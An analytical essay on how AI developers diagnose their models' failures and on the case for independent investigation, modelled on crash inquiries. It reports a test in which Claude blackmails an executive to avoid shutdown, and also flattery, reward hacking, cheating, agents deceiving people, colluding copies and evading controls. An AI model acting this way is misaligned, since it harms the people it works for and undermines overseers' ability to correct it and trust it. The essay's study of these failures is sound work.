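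GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because many of GPT-5.5's training examples mentioned them, but another reward that happened to favour goblins could also have caused the increase.

OpenAI blamed rewards of its own design in both accounts. It also concluded from the goblin case that reinforcement learning can spread a habit beyond the situations in which it was rewarded. Admitting this about goblins did the company almost no harm, so the flattery account is better evidence of candour. There, OpenAI acknowledged that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that the flattery could raise concerns about their mental health.

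### Grok's instructions

xAI explained three of Grok's failures in 2025 by pointing to its system prompt, the written instructions that guide how a chatbot responds. In February, users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

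In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without permission and bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised more checks and published the prompt. Gizmodo objected that the explanation raised more questions than it answered and that xAI had not said clearly who made the change.

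On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update late the previous evening had brought back outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. Staff experimented with the prompt to find the lines responsible. These included instructions not to be afraid to offend politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to echo extremist users instead of refusing them.

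The timing supports xAI's explanation, because Grok's behaviour changed within hours of the update, and a prompt can change a chatbot that quickly, whereas retraining usually takes much longer. But according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI had also added an instruction over the preceding weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and removed it on 8 July. xAI did not list that instruction as a cause in the statement Engadget quotes. Musk had also promised to change Grok after it gave answers he disliked. xAI attributed the offensive behaviour to old code included by accident, while reporters linked it to a deliberate change, and both may have contributed.

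xAI also wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech. This is harder to accept, because none of the quoted instructions mentions Hitler, so Grok must have learned that material in training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised, since companies first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. The experiments that xAI described varied the instructions but not the model. A better test would give the same instructions to other developers' models. If those models also praised Hitler, the instructions would be enough to explain the behaviour, but if only Grok did, xAI would have to look at how it had trained Grok.

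xAI's leaders had committed themselves to an outspoken chatbot, which is more of a political and commercial promise than a technical bet. The accounts are still a useful warning about proximate causes. If a company traces three failures in six months to bad instructions, the next thing to investigate is why bad instructions keep reaching the public.

### Why Claude attempted blackmail

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude worked for a fictional company and could read its emails. Claude learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down that afternoon, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and found similarly bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

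Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail in a test. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded blackmail by accident. The behaviour might have spread from the training that makes Claude more capable. Or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving Claude to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They mostly blamed the gap. Nearly all of the relevant training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with software tools.

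Most of their evidence is about what fixed the problem. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on a set of conversations a tenth as long, in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas, reduced it to 3% or less. Training on documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name, which suggests it was partly playing a character.

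This evidence does least to rule out the explanation that would implicate Anthropic's technical bet, which is that training for capability caused the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues rejected it because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's public version, describes testing this with tasks aimed at making the model less harmful. We would expect such tasks to help, and they reveal little about the effect of training on hard programming problems. Less than four months later, after the July incidents, Anthropic said it suspected that flawed reinforcement learning tasks had contributed to other misbehaviour.

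Critics mostly attacked a shorter claim that Anthropic made on X. It said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Futurism accused the company of blaming the internet at large. The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (here, the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps to bring it about) objects that the experiments never singled out such text, and calls the theory "all too convenient" for an AI company. It suggests that Claude may have learned from stories of people blackmailing each other, or that reinforcement learning gave it a weak drive for power. Training on many positive stories could have overwhelmed either tendency.

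One reader replied that the positive stories were still some evidence that pretraining mattered, and that the best fix for a problem doesn't necessarily show what caused it. Both points seem right. Curing a headache with a drug, for example, doesn't prove that a lack of the drug caused the headache.

The AI Futures Project had argued earlier, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, that pretraining has less influence than later training, and gave flattery as an example of a fault that usually comes from rewards. But outside researchers have found some support for Anthropic's theory. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and, before any further training, had them choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations.

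| Text used in pretraining | Bad choices on topics the added text covered | Bad choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI in a model's training data therefore seems to influence its behaviour. But adding text about misbehaving AIs did not change behaviour on topics the text did not cover, and the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI. The experiment supports Anthropic's remedy better than it supports the claim about evil AIs, and it did not involve Claude.

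Anthropic's full explanation is less self-serving than its post on X. The company admitted that its safety training had not kept up with how people used its models, and that its audits cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

### GPT-4.5, Llama 4 and Behemoth

Companies have been much less open about models that were not good enough. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published an inquiry into its disappointing models of 2025. Outsiders rely on interviews, product announcements and news reports that often cite anonymous sources.

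OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it giant and expensive, and warned that it would not do especially well on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) because it was not a reasoning model. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many tasks. In a company video that April, staff who had trained GPT-4.5 said they were now limited more by data than by computing power. They also described a software bug that had caused problems during training, although they thought the model had met its goal.

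OpenAI's staff came close to naming a limit of their own bet when they pointed to the shortage of data, since the shortage implies that more computing power alone would not have been enough. They could say so fairly safely because OpenAI already had another way forward in using reinforcement learning to train models that reason.

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. Outsiders soon found that the version of Llama 4 that ranked highly on a popular leaderboard was not one Meta had released. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle blamed differences between cloud services when others could not reproduce Meta's results. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Slashdot's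 *'Results Were Fudged'*).

Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release, and that senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. That July, the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed several technical choices, including how the model handled long texts and a change in how it assigned work to its parts during training. It also cited problems with the data and with coordinating a training run of that size. An engineer could use a list like this, though SemiAnalysis compiled it without access to Meta's records.

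Meta changed its staff before it published any diagnosis. According to LeCun, quoted by The Decoder, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Meta invested about $15 billion in the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory, and LeCun then had to report to him. In November, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave to start his own company.

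LeCun had long doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, and *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (Small, 2026) reports that he called them a "dead end" for superintelligence. *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (Olson, 2025) interprets LeCun's departure as a sign that Meta preferred copying its rivals to listening to a dissenter. But according to Windows Central, LeCun blamed Llama 4's failure on Zuckerberg's pressure on staff to move too fast. Even the company's best-known sceptic therefore gave an ordinary explanation instead of blaming scaling, although he was founding a company on a different approach and so had a reason to blame it.

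His account does not show that Meta suppressed a finding about scaling. The company kept him as its chief AI scientist for years while he publicly criticised language models, though it seems to have given his views little weight when deciding what to build.

Meta gave a partial technical explanation a year after Llama 4, when it released Muse Spark. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it had spent nine months rebuilding its methods, including its model architecture, training process and data selection. It claimed that the new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. This amounts to admitting that the old methods were poor, but Meta did not say which of them had contributed most to the problems or why nobody had noticed in time. It remained committed to scaling and described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each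 model is used to test methods for a larger one.

### Why investigators might be right to spare scaling

If a method keeps working, investigators have good reason to look elsewhere for the cause of a failure. Models trained with more computing power and more reinforcement learning kept improving quickly through 2025 and 2026. After Llama 4, many people wondered whether scaling was running out. A year later, according to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis judged that Muse Spark had closed Meta's gap with the leading models in a single release, though it still trailed on agentic tasks. Meta also reported "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning.

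Suppose an investigator at Meta in April 2025 thought there was a 30% chance that Llama 4 had disappointed because scaling was running out, and a 70% chance that its design or data were at fault. Suppose also that a rebuilt model would succeed 20% of the time in the first case and 70% of the time in the second. If the rebuilt model succeeded, the chance that scaling was to blame would fall from 30% to 11% (0.06 / 0.55). Unlike the closed team in the earlier Bayes' rule example, this investigator never ruled scaling out and would have become more suspicious of it if the rebuilt model had failed.

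This is a strong defence for disappointing models, which probably explains why so few people inside these companies blamed scaling for Llama 4, but it is much weaker for misbehaving ones. If reinforcement learning makes a model better at programming and also more likely to cheat, a higher programming score is a reason to keep using reinforcement learning, but not a reason to think it didn't cause the cheating. With GPT-4o, the good results were part of the problem, because users in the trial liked the version that flattered them.

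### The pattern that would suggest distortion

If technical bets were distorting these explanations, we would expect companies to blame a reward signal for trivial failures, but to blame operations or outside data when the evidence implicates a method they are committed to. We would also expect outsiders who later examined the same failures to blame that method more often than the companies did.

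The table gives little support to the first prediction. No company blamed its overall approach, but an honest investigator might not have done so either, because a failure like the goblin one can be explained without a theory of scaling. OpenAI blamed its rewards for both the serious failure and the trivial one. xAI always blamed operations, but its prompts really had changed. Anthropic's account fits the prediction best, because it dismissed capability training on weak evidence and then publicly stressed text that other people had written. But this is only one case out of five, and Anthropic later took flawed training tasks more seriously.

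Five explanations that companies chose to publish are also a poor sample. Users could see the flattery, the goblins and Grok's posts, so OpenAI and xAI had to say something about them. A fault in a model that only staff had used might never have led to a public explanation.

Nobody can test the second prediction yet, because no outsider has re-investigated any of the five failures with access to the company's training records. The nearest thing to such a re-investigation is the experiment by Tice and colleagues, whose results partly support the company.

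## What makes an investigation independent

Six powers determine how much control an organisation has over an inquiry into its own failure: opening the inquiry, appointing the investigators, paying them, setting the scope, controlling access to evidence and controlling the published text. xAI and Anthropic, for example, decide who sees the training records that an outsider would need to check their explanations of their models' misbehaviour.

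### Six powers

The easiest way to protect a design is never to open an inquiry, because then there is no report to criticise. NASA's managers at first avoided an independent investigation of Starliner's crewed flight by not declaring a mishap, although the flight easily met NASA's criteria for a mishap. A rule about when to investigate is therefore not enough if the managers of the failed programme decide whether it applies.

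The strongest evidence about appointment and pay comes from the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported far more honestly once the plants they audited could no longer choose and pay them and someone checked their work. The Post Office chose and paid its own investigator, Second Sight, and ended the firm's contract shortly before its last report.

Investigators seem to need distance from the people who championed a design more than they need to work for a different organisation. The team that investigated Starliner criticised NASA even though NASA had appointed it. Lockwood was a naval officer when he proved that the Navy's torpedoes ran too deep. Neither the team nor Lockwood answered to the people who had championed the design they were investigating.

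Leaders who control an investigation's scope can protect a bet even when the investigators are honest, because investigators can answer a narrow question correctly and still leave out the main cause. Ismay's managers asked him only for reasons to trust Horizon, and OpenAI's terms kept its outside investigators from examining how it had trained its models.

Chernobyl is the best evidence that an independent investigation needs access to information. The Soviet government did not appoint or pay the IAEA's advisory group, yet the group largely repeated the Soviet account until it learned about the design flaw in the reactor's control rods.

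There is less evidence that controlling the published text changes the cause given in a report. Boeing's redactions to the Starliner report removed technical detail, and NASA took more than two years to publish its summary of the CRS-7 failure, but both documents still contained criticism of the design. In those cases, control of the text mainly delayed the findings or made them hard to check.

An organisation can use any of the six powers to block an unwelcome finding. If each had a 10% chance of blocking it, the finding would reach the public only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Giving up five powers achieves little if the sixth can block the finding every time.

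### How American crash investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Titan submersible, comes closer than most bodies to holding all six powers. Congress created it in 1967 and attached it to the Department of Transportation. That department includes the FAA, which approves aircraft designs and runs air traffic control, so the board's investigators might have to blame their own department. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made the board a separate agency.

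The law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate civil aircraft accidents, so neither the airline nor the manufacturer decides whether an inquiry takes place. The president nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress funds the board, which can subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a court to enforce the subpoenas. Politics can still affect the board. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

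The NTSB cannot fine anyone or order a redesign. It determines a probable cause and makes recommendations, which regulators and companies can reject. The law also bars lawyers from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over its wording. Lawyers can still use much of the factual evidence that investigators collect.

The NTSB has only about 400 staff and cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, so it relies on what it calls the party system. It invites organisations whose products or employees were involved to send technical specialists, and the FAA takes part automatically. The specialists work in groups under NTSB investigators, examining wreckage and running tests. The board does not let lawyers or insurers represent the parties. Parties may submit their own view of the cause, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the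 board's members vote on it.

### Boeing's engineers and a jammed valve

The investigation of USAir Flight 427 shows the value and the danger of this system. The Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing 132 people. Investigators suspected that the rudder had swung fully to one side, but they did not know whether a pilot or a fault had moved it.

In *The Mystery of Flight 427* (2002), the journalist Bill Adair describes how investigators chilled the rudder's control valve and then injected hot hydraulic fluid, which made it jam. A Boeing engineer who studied the test data later noticed signs that a jammed valve could move the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. Boeing confirmed this in its own tests and told the FAA. If the inquiry had excluded Boeing, it might never have found the reversal.

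Even so, Boeing argued in its submission to the board that the evidence did not show a rudder malfunction and that a pilot could have caused the movement. In March 1999, after four and a half years, the board concluded that the rudder had most likely reversed because the valve jammed. Boeing's engineers had helped to find the fault, but the company had no vote on the board's conclusion.

The board can also exclude a party. In March 2018, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system steered into a highway barrier in California, and the driver died. During the investigation, Tesla said publicly that the crash could have happened only if the driver was not paying attention. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party for releasing information without its approval, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. The board's 2020 report blamed the driver, who had relied too much on Autopilot and had probably been distracted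 by a game on his phone, but it also blamed the limits of Autopilot, which Tesla's statement had left out.

### RAND's criticism

In the late 1990s, the NTSB asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to examine its methods. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), RAND's report, warned that the companies best placed to help with an investigation are often the ones that victims' families will sue. Those companies have reason to steer investigators away from an expensive design fault. The researchers thought this conflict was most serious in complex accidents, where the NTSB depends most on the manufacturer's knowledge. They also found that the NTSB's staff were overstretched.

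RAND wanted the NTSB to keep using manufacturers' knowledge through the party system, but to check it against independent experts from universities, government laboratories and NASA. That seems sensible, because the rudder's designers knew the valve better than anyone, and an outsider without their help might have taken years to learn what to test. But investigators still need to know enough to notice when the insiders are leading them away from something.

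This problem is more severe in AI investigations. An aircraft manufacturer's rivals, customers and regulators know a good deal about aircraft, but few people outside a leading AI company have run a training process as large as the one they would be investigating.

### What METR thinks an investigation should answer

METR, whose researchers took part in the short study at OpenAI, published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions that METR wants investigators to answer. The first covers what happened, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how an agent's reasoning changed. The second covers whether the agent deceived people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether copies of the model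 colluded.

The second group of questions concerns the root cause. METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedies would reliably fix the cause. Investigators have to reach these questions before they can blame a technical bet.

To answer them, METR thinks outsiders would need to:

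- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments
- interview staff
- search the training data with automated classifiers, to see how often similar incidents occurred during training.

A more thorough inquiry would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests would, in effect, let investigators repeat the measurement, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. They could be expensive for a large model, and smaller copies might not behave the same way. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner.

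The proposal would leave companies with considerable influence. According to The Decoder, METR would prefer independent researchers to lead an investigation, but would also accept a company's own if outsiders reviewed it in depth. A reviewer can criticise the experiments a company ran but may not know about the ones it decided not to run.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how some of these powers work in practice. In the reports, Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are, so the reviews are not investigations of failures, but they raise similar problems of access and publication.

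In May 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February report that covered automated research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also published a second version that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make, but it advised readers to use the first, which assessed the report as received.

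Anthropic had more formal control over METR's review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, published on 20 October. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. It did neither, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. They described their work as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

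An unused veto is weak evidence that the reviewers wrote freely, because reviewers who know about a veto may leave out anything that could prompt its use. But the review gave Anthropic little to object to, since the reviewers had not seen the company's underlying data.

In November, METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

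| Power | NTSB, after an air accident | METR, November assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The law requires an investigation | Anthropic agreed to it |
| Appointment | The president and the Senate choose the board | Anthropic let METR in |
| Pay | Congress | METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its free computing credits |
| Scope | The board decides | METR chose its methods, but Anthropic dropped one planned check |
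| Access | Subpoenas | Anthropic could decline requests |
| Published text | The board writes it, and parties can submit their views | METR wrote it, and Anthropic could redact non-public information |

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As part of its stated approach to risk assessments, METR had the right to tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. This helps readers see where the gaps are, but they still cannot judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

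The dropped check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic cancelled it before METR had reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that the company was reacting to an unwelcome result. But an investigator with subpoena power could have insisted on finishing it.

### What access achieved

METR's access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

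The public statement was literally consistent with that estimate, but "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of it. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement although it had the right to make redactions. The company has therefore controlled the evidence METR can show more tightly than the conclusions it can reach.

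That may be less reassuring for an inquiry into a failure. Someone who reads that a model's training caused an incident will want to know which part of the training was responsible and whether the company still uses that part, but those details are among the most likely to be left out.

### Inviting evaluators in

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing advanced models and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate.

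Anthropic has said that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would examine this material privately and publish their reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is reasonable for many risks, but AI companies' biggest technical bets are on computing power and training. The evidence that could show a bet had caused a failure is therefore the kind Anthropic has said it wants to keep private.

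Evaluators who work inside a company can also see problems that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its point about timing is correct, since agents at OpenAI were using a message board during training in May.

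Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot tell its supervisors to leave. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

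METR has taken steps to limit some of these conflicts. It is funded by donations, so it does not depend on AI companies for money. In August it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. When a member of its team at Anthropic declined a job offer from the company, METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which donors cannot provide.

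### Reporting an incident and investigating it

A law could give outsiders the power to investigate without a company's invitation. They could then demand records, question staff and reach a different conclusion from the company's about the cause. The laws passed so far mostly just require companies to tell a public body that an incident happened.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to identify a root cause.

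The law's definition of an incident is also narrow, since most categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have counted. The law does also cover some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and that protection could help an investigator more than a short official form would.

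New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. With a shorter deadline, the authorities learn of incidents sooner, but a careful diagnosis is less likely. Anthropic got the cause of its incidents wrong after six days. A good reporting law would require the facts quickly and allow more time for the explanation.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which according to the law firm Morrison Foerster is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An annual auditor might notice a company ignoring warnings about its training before anything serious happened. But auditing a company differs from reconstructing a failure, and the auditors' honesty will depend heavily on who chooses, pays and checks them.

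The European Union asks companies for more explanation. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure has a two-day deadline, and serious cybersecurity breaches have five days. Developers must later provide a root cause analysis, but they write it themselves, so the code in effect requires an internal investigation. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, though the EU's AI Act still obliges it to report serious incidents if its models are powerful enough to fall under those rules.

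The AI Act also gives the European Commission something closer to a power to investigate. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents and evaluating models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can request access to a model, including its source code, and fine companies that refuse. These powers could prevent a company from controlling investigators' access, but the law does not require the Commission to open an inquiry after each serious incident. The Commission also enforces the rules it investigates, whereas the NTSB cannot impose penalties.

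### A public board for AI failures

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled partly on the NTSB. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would instead have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could have chosen which approved organisation to use, the same weakness that let Gujarat's plants look for lenient auditors. Certifying a company's precautions also doesn't involve finding out why they failed.

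The United States has tried a public board for a related kind of failure, major security breaches. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, brought together government officials and private experts but had no subpoena power. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. That September, Microsoft said publicly that the key had most probably leaked in a file recording a computer crash.

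According to the board's April 2024 report, Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its earlier explanation was inaccurate, because it had found no crash file containing the key. Microsoft did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. The board also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Its inquiry led Microsoft to correct the stated root cause even though the board could not compel anyone to cooperate. As a major government supplier, however, Microsoft had good reason to cooperate.

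In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. The department did not need Congress's permission because the board had been created by executive order. For a board that investigates AI failures, a legal guarantee that investigators can finish a case may matter as much as the power to issue subpoenas.

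### What companies could reasonably object to

Trade secrets are a serious reason to limit disclosure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing methods that speed it up could do harm. METR has also had security problems. Attackers stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026). METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but a company might still hesitate to share its training data.

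This objection justifies withholding training methods more than it justifies withholding the causes of a failure. OpenAI disclosed that its graders had rewarded cheating, and Anthropic disclosed that it had left certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training, without teaching competitors how to build either model. If a finding cannot be made public, a government body could read the full version and confirm that the published summary had not left out a cause. The public would then have to trust that body rather than the company.

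The shortage of outside experts is harder to solve. Soon after the study at OpenAI, METR advertised for a specialist in cyberforensics, the study of evidence left by computer break-ins, at a salary of between $402,048 and $578,583. That range suggests such specialists are expensive to hire, and the US government pays its accident investigators far less. The party system could partly solve this, because a small public team could use the company's engineers to gather facts while excluding those engineers from the analysis. Engineers from rival companies could check the work of the company's engineers, although rivals would want to see the company's secrets and might have made the same bet on reinforcement learning.

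Companies may also disclose less if they expect a hostile inquiry. Suppose training is a root cause of 100 incidents. Under a friendly system, companies disclose 60 of them, and investigators correctly blame training in half of those, or 30. Under a tougher system, investigators correctly blame training in 80% of the disclosed incidents, but companies disclose only 30, so the total falls to 24. At that accuracy, the tougher system would do better only if companies disclosed at least 38 incidents.

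Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why tougher investigations work better alongside a duty to report. Even with such a duty, staff who fear an inquiry can keep fewer records, and a company that monitors its models less closely will have fewer incidents to report. Aviation reduces this fear by separating the search for causes from punishment and lawsuits. An AI board could do the same by barring the use of its conclusions in court and leaving fines to another agency. Victims would have to prove their cases from the underlying evidence, as they do after an air crash.
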